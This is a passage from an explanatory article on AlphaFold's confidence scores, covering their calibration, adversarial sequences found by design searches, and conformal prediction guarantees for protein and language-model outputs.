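Williams and colleagues had trouble finding such examples because the regions that experimenters solve are mostly ones that AlphaFold scores highly. DeepMind's calibration test has the same limitation. Calculating lDDT for a residue requires a measured position, which disordered residues often lack. The 2.76 million residues in that test therefore underrepresent the regions where low scores are most common.

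### Complexes of several chains

The scores are less reliable when AlphaFold predicts several chains together. Edmunds and colleagues examined predictions for 38 complexes from the 2022 contest and found correlations with measured accuracy of 0.67 for pLDDT and 0.70 for pTM. The largest errors were on poor predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, pLDDT was too high by as much as 0.74, and pTM by as much as 0.65. (Part of the excess in pLDDT may come from comparing it with an all-atom lDDT.)

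pTM was also too low for many good predictions, by up to 0.32. These errors partly cancelled out, so a statistical test found no overall tendency for pTM to be too high. A user who looked only at average bias would miss the cases that matter most, in which a bad structure has a good score.

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tested the scores on 50 single natural proteins and 50 natural complexes with no close relatives in AlphaFold 3's training data. They generated five structures for each and checked whether the one with the highest confidence score was also the most accurate. It was about 25% of the time for AlphaFold 3 and at most 35% for AlphaFold 2, compared with 20% for a random pick.

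A wrong pick usually makes little difference, since the five structures are often similar. On average, it lowered the TM-score by about 0.01 to 0.02. For complexes, it lowered DockQ, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a predicted interface matches the real one, by about 0.03 on average, but by more than 0.40 in the worst cases.

Feldman and colleagues also found that AlphaFold 3 gave higher confidence scores to single proteins that resembled a structure in its training data (a correlation of 0.39). They interpret this as a sign that the scores partly measure familiarity. But familiar structures may also be easier to predict, so the correlation doesn't prove that the scores are flawed.

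### Why trimming a protein raises its ipTM

Many users have noticed that ipTM, the score for how well chains fit together, rises when they cut irrelevant parts off the proteins, even if the predicted interface stays the same. Dunbrack (2025), in *Rēs ipSAE loquunt*, traced this to the formula, which aligns on the single best residue but averages over every residue in the other chain, including those irrelevant to the interface.

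Dunbrack demonstrated the problem with KRAS, a protein often involved in cancer, and the part of another protein, RAF1, that binds it. With only the compact parts of both proteins, ipTM was 0.9. Adding a disordered tail to RAF1 alone changed nothing, because the formula could still align on a RAF1 residue and average over a tidy KRAS. But when Dunbrack added 120 disordered residues to each chain, 41% of the KRAS chain was disordered. The well-placed residues contributed about 0.9 each and the disordered ones about 0.2, so the expected score was

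0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.2 = 0.61

AlphaFold's actual output was 0.59. A user might have discarded the prediction, although the interface was as good as before.

This flaw is easy to miss in benchmarks because their sequences usually come from the Protein Data Bank, where experimenters have trimmed off most of the disordered parts, but someone searching for unknown partners usually starts with full-length proteins.

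Dunbrack's replacement, ipSAE, makes two main changes. It counts only pairs of residues whose PAE is below a cut-off, usually 10 or 15 Å, and it sets the size constant d₀ from the number of residues that pass:

ipSAE(A→B) = the highest value, over residues i in chain A, of the average of 1 / (1 + (PAEᵢⱼ/d₀)²) over residues j in chain B with PAEᵢⱼ below the cut-off

The final score is the higher of the A→B and B→A results. For KRAS and RAF1 with both tails attached, ipSAE is 0.8.

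The second change, adjusting d₀, prevents an error that the PAE cut-off would cause on its own. RAF1 isn't known to bind the protein RIPK1, and their ipTM is a low 0.28. Applying the cut-off alone raises the score to 0.46, because the average then includes only the few pairs with low PAE. With so few residues left, the adjusted d₀ falls from 11.75 to 3.05 Å. A pair with a PAE of 10 Å then contributes 0.09 instead of 0.58, and the proteins' score drops to 0.04.

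ipSAE separated real complexes from false ones better than ipTM did in a small test of 40 real complexes and 70 false pairs made by mixing up their chains. Dunbrack says ipSAE still needs checking as a way to rank different predictions of the same complex. Any errors in PAE also carry over into ipSAE.

### Turning ipTM into a probability

AlphaFold was not trained to make ipTM a probability, though a score of 0.8 can look like an 80% chance that the interface is right. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026) tested how well ipTM works as a probability, using three common standards for an interface: a DockQ of at least 0.23 (acceptable), 0.49 (medium) or 0.80 (high).

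ipTM ranked predictions well. On AlphaFold 3's predictions for 1,257 pairings of an antibody with its target, the AUROC was about 0.93 at all three standards. As a probability it was poor, with a calibration error (ECE) of 0.15 for acceptable quality and 0.33 for high quality. No single number could do well at all three, because an interface is always at least as likely to be acceptable as to be high quality.

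The remedy was isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the success rate observed among similar scores and never reverses their order. It needs a separate fit for each standard. Sagadinov and colleagues also tried it on 1,922 general complexes predicted by AlphaFold 2's multi-chain version, then applied the same fit, unchanged, to 304 complexes from another source:

| Standard | ECE of ipTM, original complexes | After recalibration | ECE of ipTM, new complexes | With the old recalibration |
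|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| High | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Recalibration almost removed the calibration error on complexes like those used for the fit. On the new complexes, it reduced the error at the high standard but increased it at the other two, a clear case of distribution shift. Discrimination was much less affected, with an AUROC for ipTM of 0.87 to 0.89 on the new complexes.

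The best score to recalibrate also varies between sets of complexes. ipSAE, Dunbrack's correction to ipTM, discriminated slightly better than ipTM on the 304 new complexes (0.91 against 0.89 at the acceptable standard) but much worse on the antibodies (0.75 against 0.93), so it is not a safe replacement everywhere.

A new fit doesn't need much data. On the 304 complexes, about 30 with known structures were enough to bring the calibration error below that of raw ipTM at the acceptable and medium standards, and the high standard needed even fewer. A laboratory could therefore use a few dozen solved structures to turn AlphaFold's scores into real probabilities, provided those structures resemble the complexes it plans to study.

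## Can AlphaFold's confidence be fooled?

Most of the tests described so far used natural proteins, which nobody had altered to raise their scores. Protein designers, however, want proteins that evolution never produced, such as a drug that sticks to one target, and AlphaFold's confidence gives them a quick way to judge designs before making them in a laboratory. Some design methods search directly for sequences that AlphaFold scores highly.

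Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, tried this with rings built from several copies of one chain. They started with a random sequence, gave AlphaFold 2 several copies of it, and calculated a score from pLDDT, pTM and the evenness of the spacing between chains. Then they changed the sequence at random, mostly keeping the changes that improved the score. Within a few hundred steps, AlphaFold was usually predicting a symmetric ring with high confidence. (Designers call this method "hallucination", a use of the word unrelated to chatbots inventing facts.)

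The team chose 150 designs with a pLDDT above 70 and a pTM above 0.7 and tried to produce them in bacteria. Almost none gave a useful amount of soluble protein. A few dissolved slightly, but none of those had both the intended number of chains and the expected mix of helices and strands.

The predicted shapes were mostly fine. Wicky and colleagues kept the backbones and replaced the sequences using ProteinMPNN, a separate network that proposes amino acids to fit a given backbone. They made 96 of the new designs, and the bacteria produced 71 of them in large amounts. The median yield rose from 9 to 247 milligrams per litre of culture. About half of the 96 were roughly the right size, and a stricter test confirmed the right number of chains in at least 21. The team solved crystal structures for seven designs, and these structures differed from the predictions by a median of only 0.6 Å.

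Some of the original failures might have had nothing to do with the search, since pLDDT doesn't estimate solubility. But RoseTTAFold2, another structure predictor, doesn't estimate solubility either, and it failed to confidently predict the structures of most of the original sequences. It succeeded for almost all of the redesigned ones. Running RoseTTAFold2 before the first experiment would probably have identified most of the bad sequences.

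### Why searching for a high score breaks it

Wicky and colleagues suspected that their search had produced adversarial sequences, meaning inputs that get a high score for the wrong reasons. Image classifiers have the same weakness. A program that keeps adjusting an image to make a classifier more certain that it shows a particular object can produce an unrealistic picture that the classifier labels with great confidence.

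Calibration can't prevent this, because it describes how well a score matches accuracy on a particular group of cases. Suppose AlphaFold's predictions for 1,000 natural proteins have high scores, and 10 of them are blind spots, where the structure is wrong despite its high score. High-scoring predictions are then right 99% of the time. A researcher who keeps these 1,000 proteins and discards everything with a lower score still has the right structure for 99% of them.

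A search changes which proteins are in the group. If it reaches S sound sequences and B blind spots that all have high scores, then

share of high scorers that are sound = S / (S + B)

Among the natural proteins, 990 of 1,000 predictions with this score are right. Suppose that blind spots outnumber sound sequences by 99 to 1 in the space that the search explores. Then only 1% of predictions with the same score from the same network would be right.

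These numbers are invented, but there are reasons to expect many blind spots. A chain of 100 residues has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰, and AlphaFold learned its confidence from a tiny and unusual sample of them. The search keeps any mutation that raises the score, whether it would stabilise the real protein or only exploits a quirk of the network. A blind spot, which only has to score well, is probably much easier to reach from a random start than a working protein, which has to fold, dissolve and hold together.

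AlphaFold's training gave no reward for appearing confident, but a design search does give one. It changes the sequence instead of the network, so the network never gets the correction that a wrong, confident answer would have brought in training. (Training a language model on its own stated confidence carries a related risk.)

The amount of searching also matters. Wicky and colleagues used AlphaFold to check the redesigned sequences too, but they tried only 24 to 48 for each backbone, whereas the original search took hundreds of steps. ProteinMPNN proposed those sequences without optimizing for AlphaFold's score, so AlphaFold's quirks had less chance to accumulate in them.

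Using confidence only to choose among finished designs works better. Garcia, Dixit and Rocklin (2026), in *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success*, collected 614 designed proteins from studies published between 2012 and 2021. The designers had used Rosetta, which estimates a structure's energy, and not AlphaFold. After setting aside 44 designs with published structures, Garcia and colleagues found that 39% of the rest had worked in the laboratory. Among the half with the highest average pLDDT from AlphaFold 2 and another predictor, ESMFold, 57% had worked, which implies about 21% in the other half.

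The scores are useful, but they separated successful designs from failed ones only modestly, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.72 depending on the score. Failed designs with easy shapes often scored higher than successful designs with difficult shapes, so no single cut-off worked for all designs. The gain can be larger for binders, proteins designed to attach to a chosen target. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* reports that filtering energy-based designs with AlphaFold 2 or RoseTTAFold raised the success rate nearly tenfold.

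### Blind spots that nobody searched for

Some blind spots are easy to find without a search. Pratt, Elliott and colleagues (2025) came across one while studying mucin 22, a human protein with a repetitive sequence, and described it in *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures*. They shuffled the amino acids of the protein's repeating unit, which should have removed any biological meaning, and joined ten copies of the shuffled unit. AlphaFold 2 predicted a coiled beta solenoid with an average pLDDT of 90, compared with 78 for the solenoid in the natural protein.

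The team then generated 78 random units of 5 to 30 residues and repeated each one ten times. AlphaFold 2 folded 32 of these sequences into beta solenoids, of which 16 had a pLDDT above 80 and six above 90. Some had negatively charged residues stacked inside the coil, where they should push each other apart. For one sequence, AlphaFold's top prediction was a solenoid with a pLDDT of 92, and its second was a long helix with a pLDDT of 87.

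Nobody made these proteins, so the evidence that the structures are wrong comes from other software. Pratt and colleagues simulated the movements of two structures with stacked charges that AlphaFold had predicted with high confidence. Both became distorted, while a natural solenoid stayed stable. A program that predicts disorder also classified eight of the 32 sequences as probably having no fixed shape, but AlphaFold 2 had given seven of them a pLDDT above 70.

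AlphaFold 3 predicted 44 solenoids from the same 78 sequences, more than AlphaFold 2, but their average pLDDT was 61, compared with 77 for AlphaFold 2. Only two scored above 80. AlphaFold 3 therefore still produces doubtful structures, but usually with low confidence scores. It may still be overconfident in some cases, since it also predicted a solenoid with high confidence for a fragment of natural mucin 22 that two other predictors classified as largely disordered.

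AlphaFold 3 has a different weakness, which appears with damaged natural proteins. Feldman and colleagues replaced between 5% and 70% of the residues in each of 200 proteins. They chose changes that should be as disruptive as possible, such as replacing a small residue that avoids water with a large one that attracts it. They also favoured the middle of the sequence, which is more likely to be in the protein's core.

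AlphaFold 3 ranks its predictions with a score that combines pTM, ipTM and a penalty for clashing atoms. The average ranking score was 0.73 with 5% of residues changed and still 0.62 with 20% changed. It fell below 0.6, a common cut-off for high confidence, only when 40% were changed. Even then, the predicted structures of single-chain proteins kept the same overall fold on average. Deleting residues lowered the score more, to an average of 0.48 when 10% were missing.

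These results show how little AlphaFold 3 responds to damage, but not how often it is wrong. Feldman and colleagues measured changes in fold against AlphaFold's own prediction for the undamaged protein, and nobody determined the real structures of the mutants. Some of the lightly mutated proteins might still fold normally. The team also mutated the regions that control switching in 15 proteins known to switch between folds, and the predictions again changed little. Only the test described earlier, in which the most confident of five predictions was the best one at most 35% of the time, compared predictions with experimental structures of the same proteins.

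One likely cause is the set of related sequences that AlphaFold takes as input along with the protein's own. Damaging the protein's sequence doesn't change the related ones, which still indicate the original fold. Korbeld, Viliuga and Fürst (2026), in *Limitations of the refolding pipeline for de novo protein design*, tested this with AlphaFold 2 by randomly mutating 50 small natural proteins. A mutant passed if its pLDDT was at least 70 and its predicted backbone was within 2 Å of the original structure.

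When AlphaFold had related sequences, more than 60% of mutants passed even with 30% of their residues changed, but without those sequences almost none passed once 20% had changed. A high pLDDT can therefore partly reflect confidence about a protein's family, even when the mutated sequence would probably not fold.

Leaving out the related sequences only partly solves the problem. AlphaFold 2 needs them for most natural proteins. Without them, only about 40% of the shortest natural proteins passed the same test, and almost none longer than 150 residues did. But in several of the published design experiments that Korbeld and colleagues examined, AlphaFold separated successes from failures better when given only the designed sequence.

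### Checking with a second model and with physics

Designers still use AlphaFold's confidence, and many of their proteins work. The usual precaution is to check a design with a model that wasn't used in the search. A sequence that scores well because of a quirk in one network is less likely to score well in another, although two networks trained on similar data may share some quirks.

Li, Vlachos and Bryant (2025) tested this precaution in *Design of linear and cyclic peptide binders from protein sequence information*. Their program, EvoBind2, looks for peptides (short chains of amino acids) that bind a target protein. It mutates a peptide 1,000 times, favouring changes that raise its pLDDT in AlphaFold 2 and bring it closer to the target. A modified copy of AlphaFold-Multimer, the multi-chain version of AlphaFold 2, then makes a separate prediction.

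The target was a ribonuclease, an enzyme that cuts RNA. For each of 13 peptide lengths, the team made one peptide that scored well with both networks and one that scored well with AlphaFold 2 but poorly with AlphaFold-Multimer. Five of the 13 peptides in the first group bound the target strongly enough to count as successes (micromolar affinity or better), compared with two of the 13 in the second. This suggests that checking peptides with AlphaFold-Multimer helps, but the numbers are small. If the check made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still appear by chance about one time in five.

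Li and colleagues also compared the scores with binding strength for the seven approved peptides that showed any measurable binding. Peptides with a higher pLDDT from AlphaFold 2, the network used in the search, tended to bind more weakly, while those with a higher pLDDT from AlphaFold-Multimer tended to bind more strongly. Seven peptides are too few for a firm conclusion, but this is the pattern to expect if the search had made AlphaFold 2's score unreliable and left AlphaFold-Multimer's mostly unaffected.

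*Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes the three stages of BindCraft, a widely available design program. BindCraft first searches for a binder that gets high confidence from AlphaFold 2's multi-chain version. A relative of ProteinMPNN then replaces the amino acids away from the interface to make the protein easier to produce and dissolve. Finally, the single-chain version of AlphaFold 2, which was not trained on complexes, must reproduce the binding position, and the design must pass other checks, including physics-based scores from Rosetta.

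*One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues, 2025) reports that 10% to 100% of designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. The amino acids at the interface still come from the AlphaFold search, so searching for high confidence doesn't always ruin a design. The overall success rates don't show how much each step after the search contributes.

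A success rate means much less if AlphaFold is also used to measure success. *AlphaDesign*, which describes another search method based on AlphaFold, reports that 39% of its 50-residue binders met standard computational criteria for success, including a pLDDT above 70. Those criteria rely on the same kind of prediction that guided the design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many would bind in a test tube.

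Designers also need a score that measures the property they care about. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* examined proteins that had failed to bind the COVID-19 virus as designed and found average pLDDT scores of 90 to 93, about the same as for a control set of binders that worked. The failed proteins may well have folded as predicted, but pLDDT for a single chain doesn't estimate whether the chain will bind to another molecule.

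Scores for the interface predict binding better. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* combined laboratory results for 3,766 designed binders against 15 targets. ipSAE, Dunbrack's correction to ipTM, was among the best measures when calculated from AlphaFold 3's output. Its average precision, which measures how strongly real binders concentrate at the top of a ranking, was 1.4 times that of ipAE, a commonly used summary of PAE between chains. Adding physical measures, such as the estimated binding energy and how closely the two surfaces fit, improved the predictions.

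Requiring several models to agree would discard many designs that work, because each model misses some real binders. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared several predictors on a large set of tested designs that nobody had filtered with AlphaFold. When ranked by ipTM, the predictors recovered largely different binders in their top 1%, and few real binders appeared in every predictor's selection. A strict agreement rule may still suit a laboratory that can run only a few experiments.

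*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with such filters. Two of Anthropic's language models ran open-source design tools and ranked the results, mainly by confidence scores from three structure predictors related to AlphaFold or ESMFold. Two outside laboratories tested 1,320 designs against 15 targets, and 354 bound. In the three main sets of designs, 49% of the top-ranked designs bound, compared with 28% overall.

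Shanehsazzadeh later rescored the designs. The three predictors used in the original ranking had an average precision of 0.52, compared with 0.31 for random ordering. Seven predictors not used in the ranking did slightly better, at 0.57. Part of that difference is expected after any selection, because designs that have passed a filter vary less in the score it used.

It was hard to tell from the scores when a whole set of designs would fail. Designs for VEGF-A, a human growth factor, had a median score of 0.72, and 54 of 90 bound. Designs for maltose-binding protein, from the bacterium *E. coli*, had a similar median score of about 0.7, but none of the 90 bound.

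## What does conformal prediction guarantee?

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a single answer with a number attached. It mathematically guarantees that the set will contain the truth in at least a percentage of cases that the user chooses, such as 90%. Statisticians call the share of cases in which the set contains the truth its coverage. Conformal prediction uses examples with known answers to adjust a score, much as about 30 complexes with known structures were enough to recalibrate AlphaFold's interface score for a new group of complexes. That recalibration came with no guarantee that the new score would be right.

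The guarantee needs no assumptions about the model, so it applies even to a neural network whose inner workings we don't understand. It needs held-out examples that resemble the new cases, and it holds only on average across cases.

### From a score to a set of answers

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction:

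1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits a question. For multiple-choice questions, this can be 1 minus the probability that the model gives the answer.
2. Collect n held-out examples, which are questions with known answers that the model didn't see in training. Calculate the score of the right answer to each one.
3. Choose an error rate α and sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
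4. For a new question, return every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 held-out examples and an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, because 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives 60% to B, 25% to C, 10% to A and 5% to D, the set is B and C. If it gives 97% to B, the set is just B, and if it gives every option between 20% and 30%, the set contains all four.

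The same steps work for predicting a number, such as how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The score can be the size of the error. If the 90th smallest of 99 errors is 4 mmHg, each range extends 4 mmHg either side of the prediction. If the model also estimates its own error, as AlphaFold does, the score can be the actual error divided by the estimated one, which makes the range wider where the estimated error is larger.

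### Why the guarantee holds

The proof depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out examples and the new case is equally likely. Random draws from the same source are exchangeable. For 99 held-out examples, and assuming no ties, the argument is short:

1. Add the score of the new question's right answer to the 99 held-out scores. Nobody can calculate this score yet, but it has some value.
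2. By exchangeability, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.
3. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking 90th or lower.
4. Whenever it does, it is no higher than the 90th smallest held-out score, so the right answer is in the set.

In general,

chance that the set contains the truth = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The chance is never more than 1/(n + 1) above the target, so the method isn't wastefully cautious about coverage.

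This proof doesn't depend on the quality of the model. Even random scores would give 90% coverage, but the sets would be useless. With four options, each would have a 90% chance of being included, so the average set would contain 3.6 of them. The cut-off ensures coverage for any model, but the sets are small only when the scores discriminate well between right and wrong options.

The number of held-out examples matters. With eight or fewer, the formula requires one more score than there are, so a 90% set has to include every possible answer. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of held-out examples. For a single set of 99, long-run coverage is typically within about three percentage points of 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 examples, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

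### Ninety per cent on average

Suppose 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard. The sets contain the truth for 97.5% of the easy questions but only 60% of the hard ones. Overall coverage is

0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%

The guarantee holds exactly, yet someone who asks only hard questions gets a set without the right answer four times in ten.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give a medical example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A doctor tells each patient the range in which their blood pressure is likely to fall after treatment, and 95% of these ranges are right across all patients. The doctor could still be wrong about every patient under 25, as long as the ranges for older patients are right often enough to keep the overall rate at 95%.

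The patient wants conditional coverage, which is a 95% chance of being right for someone with exactly their age, history and symptoms. Barber and colleagues restate earlier proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that, without further assumptions, a method can guarantee this only if its ranges are infinitely long on average. The result applies when patients vary continuously, so that no held-out patient exactly matches the new one. Unless we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, the data then can't rule out any outcome for the new patient.

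Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Only 0.5% of the ranges then miss the true value, and even if all the misses fall in one group containing a tenth of the patients, that group's error rate is 5%. But 99.5% ranges can be extremely wide. The paper's main theorem shows that no method can produce substantially narrower ranges if it has to guarantee 95% coverage in every possible group of that size.

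Coverage is much easier to guarantee for a few groups chosen in advance, usually by running the whole procedure separately for each group. In the example above, the hard questions would get a higher cut-off, and their sets would grow until 90% contained the correct answer, while the easy questions would get a lower cut-off and smaller sets.

Calibrating separately for each group only works if the user can tell which group a question belongs to before knowing its answer. Each group also needs its own held-out examples, so twenty medical topics with 1,000 examples each would require 20,000 checked answers. The method adds no guarantee for a vulnerable group that nobody defined.

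### When the cases change

Suppose hard questions rise from 20% of the total to 50%, and nobody updates the cut-off. Coverage falls to

0.5 × 97.5% + 0.5 × 60% = 78.75%

The new questions are no longer exchangeable with the held-out ones, so the proof doesn't apply. A user couldn't tell this from an individual prediction set.

If the change is known, weighting can repair the guarantee. Each held-out example gets the weight

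w(x) = how common x is among the new cases / how common x was among the held-out examples

Here, a hard example gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and an easy one gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The cut-off is the smallest score with at least 90% of the total weight at or below it. The total includes the new case's own weight, which is treated as lying above all the held-out scores. Because the hard examples tend to have high scores and now count for more, the cut-off rises and the sets grow.

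Angelopoulos and Bates describe a program that detects disease in medical scans. Half of its held-out scans come from infants and half from adults, but only 5% of the hospital's patients are infants. Weighting the infant scans by 0.1 and the adult scans by 1.9 would correct the mismatch.

Weighting assumes that only the mix of cases has changed, and that each kind of case still has the same chance of each answer. It can't help if new evidence changes the right answer to a medical question. Very uneven weights also make coverage less predictable, because a handful of examples determine the cut-off.

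### When the model chooses its own test cases

Protein design produces a more awkward shift, because the model's predictions help determine which proteins it is tested on. An engineer measures some proteins, trains a model on the results and uses the model to propose better ones. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call this kind of shift feedback covariate shift. The designs are likely to include proteins that the model overrates, just as a search for high AlphaFold scores tends to find cases where AlphaFold is overconfident.

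Weighting can still work, because the engineer controls the design procedure and can calculate or estimate how likely it was to propose any sequence. That probability depends on the training data, so Fannjiang and colleagues swap the new design with each training protein in turn. They base each training protein's weight on how likely the procedure would have been to propose that protein if the new design had taken its place in the training data.

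They tested this on two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Other researchers had already measured the brightness of all 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, so every "design" had a known answer. The team trained a simple model on 96, 192 or 384 of these proteins, then drew new ones with

probability of proposing x ∝ exp(λ × predicted brightness of x)

so that a higher λ favours proteins with better predictions more strongly. For blue brightness, coverage stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%.

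The ranges became wider as λ increased. At the highest λ, with 96 or 192 training proteins, many ranges included every brightness in the data. The team found the same pattern with proteins from the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Coverage again stayed near 90%, but at the highest λ more than 17% of designs got an infinite range.

An infinite range is useless as a prediction, but it can still be a valuable warning. For red brightness, the average prediction kept rising with λ, so an engineer who looked only at predictions would have kept increasing λ. But beyond λ = 2, designs became less likely to have a range entirely above the brightness of one of the original proteins. AlphaFold's scores provided no such warning about the failed protein rings described earlier, because the scores stayed high.

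The method would be hard to apply to that kind of search, though, because the theorem requires that any sequence the procedure might propose had some chance of appearing in the training data. This is easy to arrange with 8,192 known combinations, but hard when the search could end at almost any of 10¹³⁰ sequences.

### Searching for a protein's function

Biologists often work out what a new protein does by looking for similar proteins whose function is known. Protein-Vec, a neural network for this kind of search, gives nearly every pair of proteins a similarity between 0.9995 and 1, so it's hard to tell which matches are good. *Functional protein mining with conformal guarantees* (Boger, Chithrananda and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal risk control to choose a similarity cut-off. This extension of conformal prediction limits the average of an error the user chooses, such as the share of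 returned matches that are false.

The team set a limit of 10% false matches and looked for matches to the genes of a synthetic bacterium that has only the genes it needs to live. When its makers first described it, almost 20% of its protein-coding genes had no known function. The team found matches for 39.6% of these genes. However, the limit was so strict that in tests they found only about a quarter of the true matches.

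A conformal set can also be empty, which is sometimes the right result. Boger and colleagues gave part of a COVID-19 antibody, which isn't an enzyme, to a program that classifies enzymes. Both of the program's own selection rules assigned it an enzyme function, but the conformal cut-off returned an empty set.

Boger and colleagues also showed that a cut-off chosen for one task can miss far more matches on another. They chose one that should miss only 1% of related proteins in a database of protein families, then used it to shortlist candidates for a slower program that compares three-dimensional structures. The shortlist missed about 18% of that program's strong matches on average, and 71% for the worst protein. This didn't violate the guarantee, which covered only the first task. They note that exchangeability is often doubtful in biology anyway, since researchers have studied some organisms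 far more than others and have sequenced only a fraction of life on Earth.

### Deleting claims until the rest are safe

Conformal prediction works for language models on multiple-choice questions without any changes. Free text is harder because the number of possible replies is unlimited, and a set of 500 replies would be too long to be useful.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, get around this problem by treating a vague statement as a set of precise ones. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true if Lincoln was born on any farm in Kentucky, so it is more likely to be true than a statement that names the farm. Making a reply less specific therefore has the same effect as enlarging an answer set, and a simple way to make it less specific is to delete claims.

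Their method splits a reply into claims and scores how likely each one is to be true. The best-performing score was the number of times a claim reappeared when GPT-4 answered the same question five more times. For each held-out reply, a person marks every claim as true or false, and the software finds the lowest cut-off that leaves no false claims. Suppose a reply has four claims with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and only the one scoring 3 is false. The cut-off is then just above 3, which also removes the true claim scoring 1.

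Each held-out reply has its own safe cut-off. As before, the method sorts these cut-offs and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The proof is also the same. The new reply's safe cut-off is equally likely to have any rank, so the chosen cut-off is high enough with probability at least 1 − α. A safe cut-off always exists because a reply with no claims left counts as correct.

The guarantee applies to the whole reply. With an error rate of 20%, at least 80% of filtered replies should contain no false claims, which is a much stronger condition than 80% of claims being true.

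Mohri and Hashimoto hand-checked GPT-4's replies to 50 prompts from each of three data sets. For short biographies, less than a third of the replies were free of false claims before filtering. Filtering raised this to about 80% but deleted around half of the claims. For questions people typed into Google, filtering raised the share of replies without false claims by about 15 points, from a little over 75%, and deleted a quarter of the claims. The gain was similar for mathematics problems, where filtering deleted only a tenth of the claims.

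Filtering can remove the answer from a reply. One problem asked for i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 got the middle term wrong and gave a total of 3i instead of i. The filter removed the errors and kept the correct values of the other two terms, so what remained was true but didn't answer the question. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, a 2025 follow-up, describes the original method as scoring each claim independently. A filter that does this can keep a step in an argument after deleting the step it depends on.

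Fifty prompts is also a small sample. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split the prompts in half, using one half to set the cut-off and the other to test it, and the share of correct replies had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. A developer who aimed for 80% with so few examples could easily end up with 70%.

### Keeping more of the reply

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) gives an example of how much of an answer may have to be deleted to meet a strict target. When asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, replied that the vaccine is for adults over 50, takes two doses two to six months apart, and is needed once in a lifetime. Reaching a 90% guarantee meant deleting nearly all of this answer.

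In one of three improvements, the team replaced the single score with a learned combination of four, which better separated true claims from false ones. On a set of medical questions, this raised the share of claims kept at the 90% level from 24% to 39%.

They also let the cut-off depend on features of the question, so that the guarantee holds within chosen groups. With the original method, the error rate for biographies varied with views of the person's Wikipedia page, and replies about obscure people were less reliable than the guarantee suggested. The new method corrected this by deleting more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones.

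The most interesting change was to let the guarantee vary by question. The software picks a level that should preserve at least 70% of the claims and reports it to the user. For the shingles question, the level was 63%, and almost the whole reply was kept. Across the medical questions, the reported levels ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the share of replies with no unsupported claims. The level therefore works as a calibrated confidence score for the whole reply. A 63% chance that medical advice contains no errors isn't very reassuring, but the user is told the risk.

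However, the ground truth was less reliable than in Mohri and Hashimoto's study. GPT-3.5-Turbo itself judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, and language models had written some of the reference answers. The guarantee therefore covers agreement with those judgments, including any mistaken ones.

### Testing the guarantees under changed conditions

Giving a model reliable documents should make its claims easier to check. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested conformal filtering in this setting on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions. At strict targets, many of the filtered replies were empty or said nothing useful.

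The usual measure of success counts an empty reply as correct, which hides this problem. Suppose a filter empties 60% of replies, and a quarter of the rest contain a false claim. The measured success rate is 60% + 40% × 75% = 90%, but only 75% of the non-empty replies are free of false claims. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of replies that aren't empty, the share of those that are correct, and whether the filtered reply still contains enough to answer the question.

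The guarantee also failed when the test questions differed from the held-out ones, and when the team added distractors, which are plausible but false claims. A cut-off chosen on ordinary replies allows only for the number of high-scoring false claims those replies usually contain, so it is too low if someone adds more. The guarantee could also fail if a user deliberately looked for questions that the filter handles badly, since those questions wouldn't be exchangeable with the held-out ones.

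Coverage can fail even when the model and the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and temperature, which makes the model's probabilities more even or more extreme.

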